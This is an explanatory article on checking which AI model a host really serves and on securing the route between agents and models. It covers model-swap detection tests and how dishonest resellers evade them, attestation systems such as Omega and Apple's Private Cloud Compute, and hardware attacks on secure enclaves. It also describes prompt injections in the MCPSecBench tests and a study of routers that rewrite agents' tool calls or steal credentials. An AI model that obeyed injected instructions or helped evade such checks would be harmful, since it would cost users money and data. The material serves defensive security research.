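A model can pass a fingerprint test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, even though its performance in medicine collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model but disabled or reduced its reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering.

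### Comparing two samples of answers

Fingerprinting requires a list of candidate models. Without one, an auditor can collect many answers to the same questions from the official service and the reseller, then test whether one model could have produced both sets. The audit did this with a method called model equality testing.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain the statistic behind it, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Then

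MMD² = (average similarity of two official answers) + (average similarity of two reseller answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one official and one reseller answer).

If the same model wrote everything, a mixed pair is as similar on average as any other pair, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose each model has to name a shirt colour in one word. The real model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "navy" 20%, and the substitute gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the real model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the substitute, and also 0.5 for one answer from each model. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

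Two samples will differ somewhat by chance alone. To allow for this, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

In the reseller audit, 40 of 66 such comparisons showed a difference. On the researchers' own endpoints, the method missed 19% of the swaps and made more mistakes than LLMmap.

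### How a dishonest host can pass

Cai and colleagues studied how a host could avoid detection. One way is to serve a compressed version of the right model, which stores the weights less precisely and costs less to run. Earlier researchers had trained programs that could identify, with about 98% accuracy, which of several models wrote a text. Similar programs that Cai and colleagues trained to tell a model from its compressed version did no better than guessing. Standard exams were little help either, since Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when compressed. The MMD test detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time.

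A reseller can also swap the model for only some requests. The MMD test could often detect a compressed large model that answered every request, but when the compressed model answered only 20% of them, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, the same as the false-alarm rate for an honest host. In the shirt-colour example, swapping a tenth of the requests lowers the share of "blue" answers from 80% to 77% and gives an MMD² of 0.0018, compared with 0.18 when every request is swapped. MMD² is a hundred times smaller because it depends on the square of the difference.

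A host can also recognise benchmark questions, because they are public. It can send requests that match them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Asking the model its name is an even easier check for the host to defeat. When Cai and colleagues gave three other models a hidden instruction to identify as LLaMA, made by Meta, the models' answers often did so.

Signed replies wouldn't help, because a reseller can sign a false model name. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware attestation of the software and weights the host has loaded.

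### Sixty test questions

Some assumed figures show what a modest audit could achieve. Suppose a reseller swaps a tenth of its requests at random, and a test question exposes a swapped model half the time. Each question then has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of catching the reseller, and the chance that 60 questions all miss is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

or about 5%. This is a good result for a small number of questions, but it relies on several assumptions.

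The questions must be independent. If the reseller assigns each customer to one model for the whole day, an auditor who sends all 60 questions in one afternoon has a 90% chance of reaching only the real model. Spreading the questions over many days and accounts would make them more independent.

The questions must also reliably distinguish the two models. If the substitute is so similar that a question exposes it only one time in 20, the chance of missing it rises from 5% to 74%, and the auditor needs about 600 questions to bring that chance back to 5%.

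The example also assumes that an honest host never fails a question. If an honest host fails each question 1% of the time, it has a 45% chance of failing at least one of the 60. Auditors therefore have to count failures and set a threshold, which makes small swaps harder to catch. The audit also fails if the reseller recognises the questions, however many there are.

### Newer tests

Later researchers have made the tests cheaper and more sensitive. *KBF* (2026) presents a fingerprint based on questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the fingerprint detected all 155 swaps that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and it wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest controls.

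Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask simpler questions, such as a request to choose a number, letter or colour from a list. Models have favourites, and the favourites differ. The auditor asks each of five questions 50 times and compares the number of times each answer appears with the number expected if both sources used the same model:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

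A large total suggests a different model. The auditor then combines the five results so that one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. For four models on which Miao and colleagues examined costs, the method was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per audit.

An auditor can use the same counts to estimate how many requests a reseller sends to a substitute model. If the real model picks the number 7 in 30% of its answers, a known substitute picks it in 70%, and the reseller's answers contain it 34% of the time, then the reseller is swapping about a tenth of its requests. Miao and colleagues tested this estimate only in simulations. They acknowledge that a reseller could recognise the questions, which seems easy when the same five questions arrive 50 times each. An honest reseller can also fail the audit if it changes the model's settings or adds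 its own instruction.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle both partial swaps and differences between honest hosts. Their method requires a copy of the claimed model, so it works for open models but not for GPT-5. The auditor runs each answer through that copy and calculates

z = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²,

where *s* is how surprising the copy finds each token, *H* is the surprise it would expect on average at that point, σ² is the variance of that surprise, and the sums run over the whole answer. An honest host's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together, while a swapped model produces a few answers with very high scores. The auditor therefore first adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the answers with *z* above 3.

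Mei and colleagues tested this method on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and it falsely flagged each endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. When a closely related model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the swap in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the length of the answers. When they adjusted the MMD test and another older method to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected any of these swaps in short answers.

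The method rarely detected one substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, which is the previous version of the claimed model. When this substitute ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of all requests. The method also flagged a host that openly adds its own instructions to requests, doing so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long answers.

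### Faults without fraud

An honest company can also serve a model badly. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three bugs that had lowered the quality of its Claude models over the previous weeks. From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two bugs. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next token.

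About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had one request sent to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Such dependence between requests would spoil the 60-question test.

Anthropic had full access to its own servers and still took weeks to find the causes. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. An outside auditor would have seen only that the answers had changed, and might have suspected a model swap.

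When a developer publishes its model's weights, many companies can host the model, and each can introduce faults. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares how different hosts run Kimi K2. It sends each host 4,000 requests and measures whether the model calls a tool when it should and whether the call has the right format. If an agent's call to order a shirt is badly formatted, the shop's software may reject it.

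For the first measure, Moonshot calculates

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. Kimi's answers vary from run to run, so even the official service scores only about 84% against itself, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. In November 2025, two of 12 outside hosts fell short with one version of the model: Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%.

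The formatting results suggest a common cause. Four hosts formatted between 72% and 73% of their calls correctly, and SGLang, a free program for running models, scored 73%. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how such errors arise in vLLM, a similar program. The genuine Kimi K2 produced only 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service, mainly because the marker that prompts the model to start its reply was missing. After an engineer and Moonshot fixed this and another formatting fault, the number rose to 1,007. Most of the remaining gap came from calls to tools that the request hadn't offered, because vLLM lacked the block on such calls that Moonshot's service has.

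Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released alongside Kimi K2.6, traces many of the poor results users reported to wrong settings. The company now gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before release, and it promises a public ranking. Moonshot has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells access to Kimi and judges other hosts by how closely they match its own service. It has published half of the tool-call questions, which lets customers repeat the test but could also let a dishonest host recognise it.

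## How the Omega system proves what a cloud server is running

Outside tests can miss a careful model swap. Remote attestation gives the customer evidence from inside the server. The processor reports which software the server has started and signs the report with a key that the cloud operator doesn't hold. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, a December 2025 paper by researchers in Munich and Lisbon, describes Omega, a system that extends this report to the agent, its model and the result of each request. The paper covers the design, the assumptions behind it and a partial prototype.

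### How a server attests to its software

Cloud operators usually divide each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor, the program that runs them, can normally read all their memory. A confidential virtual machine blocks this access. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the machine's memory and keeps a table recording the owner of each part, so the hypervisor can't read the data or change it without being detected.

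A distant user can't see whether a server has this protection or what code it is running. Suppose the user's phone wants to know before it sends the shirt order. When the virtual machine started, a security processor on the chip computed a hash of the code in its memory. This hash is the measurement. The phone now sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the security processor signs the two together:

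report = signature(measurement, nonce).

The phone checks three things. The signature must come from a key that AMD's certificates link to a genuine AMD chip. The nonce must be the one the phone just sent; otherwise the operator could replay an old report from when the server was still running the expected software. The measurement must equal the value the phone expects.

The software's publisher can supply the expected value. Users who have the files can also calculate it themselves, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, lists a public tool for doing so. A match proves only that the server started the expected code. If that code ignores the $30 limit because of a fault, the measurement will still match.

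### Adding the graphics processor

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), but an ordinary confidential virtual machine protects only the central processor's memory. The hypervisor could still read the model's weights, the shirt order and the reply from the GPU's memory. Some newer GPUs, including the Nvidia H100 that Omega uses, have a confidential mode that prevents this.

The GPU signs its own report with a key traceable to Nvidia. The report covers the GPU's identity, the version of its built-in software and whether it supports the confidential mode. Omega's software checks this report from inside the virtual machine. The two processors then verify each other's certificates, agree on keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU rejects requests that arrive any other way, such as from the hypervisor.

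The user needs to know that the two reports belong together, and that the encrypted connection from the phone ends inside the attested machine. Omega therefore puts more into the report that the AMD chip signs:

report = signature(measurement, nonce, hash of GPU report, hash of server's public key).

The phone uses that public key to agree on a secret key with the server, by a standard method in which each side sends the other a public value and keeps a private one. An eavesdropper who sees both public values can't work out the secret key. The phone does all this once and encrypts its later requests with that secret key.

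### Many agents in one machine

The obvious way to protect a shopping agent would be to give it a confidential virtual machine of its own. This is expensive at scale. Such a machine took about 18 seconds to start in the researchers' tests, compared with about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 per server. Omega instead runs many agents in one confidential machine, which means that it has to protect them from each other as well as from the operator. It does this with three privilege levels, which the processor enforces:

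| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Measures the software that loads after it and sets the permissions of the lower levels |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, checks their outside calls, keeps the log and connects to the GPU |
| 2 (lowest) | Agents and the model service | Run separately from each other, with no direct access to the network or storage |

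The chip itself measures only the trusted monitor. The monitor measures the next piece of software before it runs, compares the result with a reference value and stops the start-up if they differ. It also adds each measurement to a running record, which works roughly like this:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next component).

Changing any component, or the order in which the components load, changes the final value. The user can therefore trace the whole set of programs back to the single measurement the chip signed.

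Omega's prototype doesn't yet have the three levels, and the researchers also tested it without the measured start-up. They estimated separately how much time the levels would add. Moving from one level to another and back takes about a hundredth of a millisecond, which would add at most 0.03% to an agent's task time. The estimate is reasonable, but nobody has tested whether the levels would contain a hostile agent on a running Omega machine.

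### One identity for the agent and its model

When the shirt order arrives, Omega fetches and measures the agent's code, the model and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises a model for one job). After the agent finishes, Omega also measures the user's request, the user's rules and the result, and combines everything with a new nonce in a second report. The user can then check that this agent, with this model and this adapter, produced this answer to this request.

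The method is called differential attestation because Omega reuses the measurements of parts that haven't changed. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the request and the result took about 0.2 seconds. Producing the evidence for a first order could therefore take more than 25 seconds, while later orders would take a fraction of a second.

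A reseller on such a platform could not pass off Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini, because the two models have different hashes. A router could attest to its own software in the same way. But to check the model, the user has to know the right hash. If the model's weights are secret, the developer would have to publish the hash and agree to run the model on a platform of this kind. Neither step would help a user whose reseller declined to offer attestation.

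*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* lists model attestation as the defence against backdoors. Attestation stops a host from replacing a clean model with a tampered copy, but it can't help if the backdoor entered during training, as with the 250 poisoned documents.

Omega's proof is weaker for outside tools. The researchers say that Omega must measure these tools before they influence an agent, and they rely on this to stop false or altered ones. Their description of the protocol explains how Omega measures the code, models and adapters that it loads itself, but not how a shop's search tool, running on the shop's own computers, would supply comparable evidence. The shop would probably need attested hardware too.

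The researchers proved the core of the protocol with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. They assumed that an attacker can read, change and block every message on the network, and that the reports from the AMD and Nvidia chips are sound. Under these assumptions, a user who has verified the first report shares a secret key with a valid Omega machine, and the attacker doesn't know the key. A user who has verified the second report has a result that a valid machine computed for that request. Tamarin took about 200 seconds to run the proof.

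### The check before each purchase

A genuine agent and a genuine model can still buy the wrong thing. Omega therefore checks every message that an agent sends to a tool or another agent against a policy, a list of conditions that the agent's supplier writes and the user completes. For the shirt, the policy might be

allow = (shop is approved) AND (action is "buy") AND (price ≤ $30) AND (number of purchases ≤ 1).

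The program that applies the policy runs in the orchestrator, at level 1, where the agent can't change or bypass it. If the agent tries to buy a $39 shirt, the program blocks the call and returns an error. The agent can then try again with a cheaper shirt. The policy can also require the user's approval for a particular action.

The program can check only what is in the message. It can compare the price that the agent sends to the shop with $30, but not the price that the shop later charges. It also applies its policy as written, including any mistakes. If someone mistyped the name of the action whose calls the program should count, the limit of one purchase would never take effect, and the attestation would still confirm that this policy was in force.

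Omega records each step in an append-only log that exposes later changes. The log covers the start and end of an agent and each model request, tool call, policy decision and result. The user receives the relevant entries with the result and can use the attestation to confirm that they came from a genuine Omega machine. If the bank asked why the agent had bought a $29 shirt, the log could show that Omega had blocked a $39 order a moment earlier, but not that the search tool had left out an $18 shirt.

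### Speed and attack tests

The Omega prototype ran on a server with two AMD processors and one Nvidia H100. A new agent started in about a tenth of a second, 181 times faster than a new confidential virtual machine. Omega also used about a tenth of the memory that separate confidential virtual machines needed for the same number of agents.

The researchers measured complete tasks with WebArena, a set of websites on which agents do jobs such as shopping and managing orders. Each agent turn took 5% to 20% less time on Omega than with one confidential machine per agent. On average, Omega was 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, neither of which has this protection. These slowdowns don't fit well with the researchers' statement that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential systems, and the figures leave out the time for measuring components. The GPU's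 confidential mode reduced the model's output by less than 3%.

The evaluation also included a simulation of 12 hours of traffic, with 10,000 agents and about a million requests on 64 servers. When each agent had its own confidential machine, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds to begin. Omega cut that wait by a factor of about 20, to roughly the same as with containers.

To test Omega's security, the researchers adapted MCPSecBench, a public test of attacks on agents that use MCP. They wrote their own attacks in five groups, with 20 user requests in each, and used imitation tools that recorded any harmful call. One attack gave the agent a hidden statement that people must always buy guitars in pairs, and another gave it a hidden instruction to add 1,000 to any sum before transferring money. Against GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, between 90% and 100% of the attacks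 in each group succeeded without Omega's policies, and none succeeded with them.

The researchers knew the attacks and wrote a policy to block each one, which makes this perfect score less surprising. The test shows that Omega enforces a rule once it has one, but not that a user would have thought of the rule beforehand. For the inflated transfer, the policy only required the user to confirm, so the defence depends on a user who meant to send $125 noticing that the screen shows $1,125.

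Blocking the harmful call doesn't always get the job done, either. The researchers measured how often three models made the correct call:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

Error messages from the policy check helped the models recover a little, but the smallest one still failed almost three-quarters of the time. A user of that agent would probably not get the shirt, but would not lose any money either. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a reply from the model.

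### Attacks on the memory chips

All of these guarantees assume that the processors work correctly, and they do not cover physical attacks, denial of service or side channels (indirect leaks, such as traces of data left inside a chip). Omega also assumes that a component behaves as measured, so it does not defend against a break-in that happens after it has checked the component.

TEE.fail, an attack that involves tampering with a server's hardware, was made public two months before the Omega paper. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot, and must also control the server's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays an account that the attack takes three minutes and that the protections of AMD, Intel and Nvidia can no longer be trusted afterwards. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which the latest protected servers use,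 whereas two attacks from the previous month worked only on the older DDR4.

The weakness is that the processors always encrypt the same data in the same place in memory to the same text, so someone who watches the traffic can gradually learn which text stands for which data. TEE.fail recovered attestation keys this way and used them to pass Nvidia's attestation while the work ran on an unprotected GPU. A thief with such a key can sign a false report on any computer, so the damage isn't confined to the server with the device in it.

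AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) describes the result of TEE.fail as a loss of confidentiality for data in use, but AMD plans no fix because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) also kept such attacks out of scope. Omega excludes them too, so TEE.fail doesn't contradict its claims. But a cloud operator has physical access to its own servers, and Omega is meant to protect its users from that operator.

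In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues described a different attack on DDR5 memory in *DDRop* (2026). They built a small circuit board that blocks some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, because the processor can tell that an entry is encrypted but not whether it is the latest. The attack affects protected machines from both Intel and AMD, and on Intel's the group also used it to forge attestation reports. The attacker again needs control of the server as well as the circuit board, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

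### Attacks that need only software

Attacks by an operator who never touches the hardware are more troubling for Omega. *Mior* (2026) presents one against SEV-SNP, the AMD technology on which Omega runs. While the server starts, a hostile operator diverts some of the security processor's memory traffic to a device they control. The start-up checks still pass, but important memory protections never take effect. The hypervisor can then read and change the protected machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

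Omega is explicitly designed to withstand a hostile hypervisor, such as the one in this attack, but it assumes that the chip works correctly, and the attack breaks that assumption. If an operator used such an attack on the shirt order, the phone would receive a report with the right nonce, the right measurement and a valid signature, and would then send the user's address to a server with no working protection.

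*SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets privileged software recover data that protected machines leave in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. AMD assigned the flaw an official vulnerability number. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes both attacks as exposing data, but describes only Mior as changing memory and forging reports. Skyfall is also one of the side channels that Omega excludes.

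*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how to use software alone to extract the secret seed used to derive the key that signs attestation reports on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A user who accepts reports from Milan processors therefore can't be sure that a chip signed them. Omega's test server used a newer generation.

Even an accurate report from a sound chip doesn't establish which server is at the other end of the connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of seven ways to tie a report to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of them prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, so that the user verifies a genuine server and then encrypts the data for a different one. The flaw affects products in use, including Meta's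 Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Omega's proof doesn't rule out every version of this problem, because it guarantees a connection to some valid Omega machine, not to one in a particular building, and it assumes the chips' reports are genuine.

A server's location matters because of the physical attacks. Intel advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and suggests that owners use certificates to identify which servers are theirs. A report from a server in a guarded data centre therefore deserves more weight than an identical one from an unknown location. An anonymous reseller that offered attestation from a computer in its own office would have enough time to install a device on the memory.

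### What an iPhone checks before it sends a request

Omega is a research prototype, but Apple has run a service with similar aims, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for the user's own device. The device automatically encrypts each request so that only approved servers can read it. It approves a server only if the server's attested measurement matches a software release in a public transparency log, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains. If Apple gave one user's server special software, either the server would fail this check or Apple would have to add a log entry that outsiders could see.

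Anyone can inspect the software in the log, but mostly as compiled code, which is hard for people to read. According to 9to5Mac, Apple promised to publish every production version, including the operating system and applications, so that researchers could compare it with the log. It has released source code only for some key parts. These include the code that creates and checks attestations, which Apple licenses only for analysis, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. Researchers can also run the server software on their own computers, and Apple pays them for reporting flaws.

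*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, argued that Apple's attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has since examined Apple's controls over the system that sets up the servers. Its report, Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), covers the year to April 2026. But Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and controlled the signatures, so no second manufacturer provided evidence to support an attestation.

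That changed somewhat in June 2026, when Apple announced that it would also run the service on Google's cloud, with Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the attestation for any component that could leak user data will depend on at least two independent manufacturers. An attacker who had stolen a key from an Intel processor would then also need to defeat a second company's evidence. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service, which should make it harder to add a tampered-with machine unnoticed.

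Google says in a Google Cloud post that the software running beneath the virtual machines is open source, so outsiders can read all of it. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept, and planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Unlike Omega, the service keeps no record of an agent's actions that a user could later show to a shop or a bank. Its servers keep no user data after a request, which protects privacy but rules out such a record.

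In July 2026 an outside researcher described a serious flaw in the program that sets up Apple's servers. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker who could supply a server's configuration could plant files on it during start-up and redirect some of its operating data, including data about AI requests, to a computer they chose. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. The flaw was in software that Apple had published, so comparing a server with the public log would not have revealed it. The researcher found it by running that software in Apple's test environment and reading the source code, where a function for validating the configuration was empty.

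## A study of 428 routers between agents and models

If an agent sends a shirt order through a router, the order can leak before it reaches any protected server. Many agents use routers because a router gives users one account and one key for many models, can switch providers when one fails, and often costs less.

### Why a router sees everything

To use a router, the user replaces the provider's web address in the agent's settings with the router's. The agent's encrypted connection then ends at the router. The router decrypts the shirt order, checks the user's account, adds its own key for the provider's service and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The answer returns by the same route. An eavesdropper on the network can read neither connection, but inside the router both the order and the answer are plain text. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows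 Too Much* that routers work this way by design, so a dishonest operator doesn't need to break into anything.

The router can also change the answer. Suppose the model returns this tool call:

order(shirt = blue, price = $29, deliver to = user's home).

A dishonest router could replace the address and leave the rest of the tool call unchanged. The orchestration layer never sees the original call, so it carries out the altered one with the user's login and payment credential. The shop then receives a valid order from a real customer. Programming agents are at greater risk because their tool calls include commands that run on the programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions.

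*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of these attacks. It distinguishes altering tool calls from copying secrets that pass through the router, such as passwords and keys. Copying changes nothing the user could notice.

Routers also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example from the study in which a programmer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its access from a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to the company that hosts the model. All four can read and change everything, but the programmer chose only the reseller.

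### Decoy keys and altered commands

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from Shopify stores and from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces. They collected 400 free ones from public online communities. They opened an account with each router and ran a programming agent through it in an isolated environment. The agent worked on randomly selected tasks that involved typing commands, installing software and editing files. It executed every tool call the router returned, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second AI agent reviewed the suspicious cases.

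The researchers also let decoy credentials pass through the routers. Some were keys to their own accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud service. Nobody else had a reason to use these keys, so any activity on an account meant someone had taken its key from the traffic. Another decoy was the key to a wallet holding less than $50 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. Crosley breaks down the results:

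| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until a condition was met | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a decoy AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for 9 routers that inject tool calls, 2 that evade detection and 18 that misuse credentials. The first two figures match the original, although the 2 are among the 9. The 18 appears to be the sum of the 17 AWS cases and the one emptied wallet, which is right only if no router did both. If 18 is correct, between 18 and 27 routers had at least one of these faults, or about 4% to 6% of the sample, because some of the injecting routers may also have misused credentials.

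The true share could be higher, because a router that copied a key and never used it would not appear in the table. A test can also easily miss an injection. One of the two evasive routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a tester who sent it 60 would have had only ten chances to see an attack. Spreading requests over many accounts helps to expose a partial model swap, but it would have hidden this attack completely if the router counted each account separately. The other router acted only on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go, and only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

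The table can also list a theft under the wrong company. If a free router passes its traffic to another relay, the thief may be that relay or a later one.

Paid routers look safer with credentials, but 28 is a small number. If paid routers misused AWS keys exactly as often as free ones, at a rate of 17 in 400, the chance of finding none among 28 would be

(1 − 17/400)²⁸ ≈ 0.30,

or 30%. The one paid router that injected code makes up 3.6% of its group, compared with 2% for the free ones, and that difference means even less.

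### How honest routers join the chain

Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments to see how an honest router could expose its users. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in Chinese forums and chat groups that router operators visit. Strangers used the key to process 100 million tokens, and the researchers could have read the traffic of more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

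The researchers then set up poorly secured relays of their own. Other operators found these and built them into their own chains, so the people whose sessions passed through them had probably never heard of them. The relays carried about 2 billion tokens, along with 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking its user first. A malicious owner of the relays could have changed those commands directly, without a hidden trigger.

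### Which routers the sample represents

Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two free software templates dominated among the free routers. The study excludes routers that serve large companies or admit customers by invitation, so its percentages describe a market in cheap resold access.

Lenhard (2026) tracks 49 relays in a similar market in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*. The ten cheapest sell access at median discounts of 94% to 98%, so they are presumably not paying the official rate for the models they claim to supply.

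The best-known routers are much larger. Fu and colleagues report that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, and that users have downloaded one packaged form of the LiteLLM gateway more than 240 million times. A 2% injection rate among free routers cannot be used to estimate how often OpenRouter or LiteLLM alters a tool call.

Better evidence about OpenRouter's suppliers appeared in November 2026. Since July, a team led by HD Moore at the security company Dragos had sent about two million prompts to popular AI services, each with its own decoy keys, passwords or web addresses. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three model hosts, stolen prompts and companies that ignored requests for "zero data retention". None of the three hosts knew of the break-in until Dragos contacted them, according to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), and the earliest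 break-in dated from mid-July.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The announcement also said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. A customer of a reputable router can therefore still lose data to a host behind it. The Dragos decoys reveal who reads prompts, but they can't detect an altered answer.

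### Checks on the user's side

Fu and colleagues tested 400 malicious alterations of model answers on the programming agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The crudest kind replaced the model's whole answer with a malicious tool call. Subtler kinds kept the genuine calls and added a malicious one, or rewrote the explanation so that the extra call seemed to belong. Without added protection, none of the agents stopped any kind of alteration. A list of permitted commands and a review by another model each helped, but neither solved the problem.

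Liu and colleagues had more success with a strict filter that blocks downloads from unlisted sites and installation of unlisted software. In their own test, it stopped all 1,000 malicious calls and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But the filter missed every attack when they simulated an attacker who knew about it and hid the malicious code somewhere the filter allowed.

A shopper's spending limit has the same weakness. It would stop a router from raising the order to $300, but unless the policy also fixes the delivery address, the router could still have a $29 shirt sent to a stranger.

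### Sealing the router

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read or alter the traffic. A small relay program runs in an enclave, a protected area of a server that can attest to its code, much as Omega's confidential virtual machine can. The rest of the router stays on the operator's ordinary machine.

The user's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which passes requests and answers on unchanged and holds the list of provider addresses it may contact. The ordinary machine checks the user's account, chooses which provider account to use, stores the provider keys and handles billing. The two parts exchange 18 fields, none of which can carry a network address or text from the order. The operator can tell the enclave to use OpenAI, for example, but the enclave looks up OpenAI's address itself, so the operator can't divert the order to its own computer.

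A program on the user's device, the sidecar, checks the enclave before the order leaves the device. Its rule is

send = (hardware signature is valid) AND (debugging is off) AND (measurement is the expected one) AND (nonce is fresh) AND (certificate belongs to this connection).

The last condition confirms that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. If any check fails, the sidecar sends nothing. Xie and colleagues criticise earlier attested routers for letting users verify the enclave only after sending their data.

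To get the expected measurement, the user compiles the source code that the operator publishes. The user then compares the result with the measurement the operator has signed and checks that the signed record is in a public transparency log. Somebody also has to read the code, because a relay that copies passwords would still pass attestation. The relay is only 851 lines long, so a coding agent can do much of the reading. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults to test this, Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm about the clean version. Someone trying to deceive users would probably hide a fault more carefully.

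The protection adds little delay. For a short request, the relay added 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without an enclave. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Real providers took about a second to answer, so a shopper would not notice the difference.

AEGIS blocked every type of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, all of which worked on an ordinary router. The operator can still see the size and timing of each message, though, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can sometimes reconstruct parts of an answer from these. They exclude physical attacks from their threat model, as Omega does, and assume that the provider is honest. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its users have to trust Amazon.

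AEGIS also protects only one link in a chain. Xie and colleagues connected it to three services, including OpenRouter, which decrypts the request again. They suggest that an attested router could require attestation from the next one, but they haven't built this.

### Signing the link between request and answer

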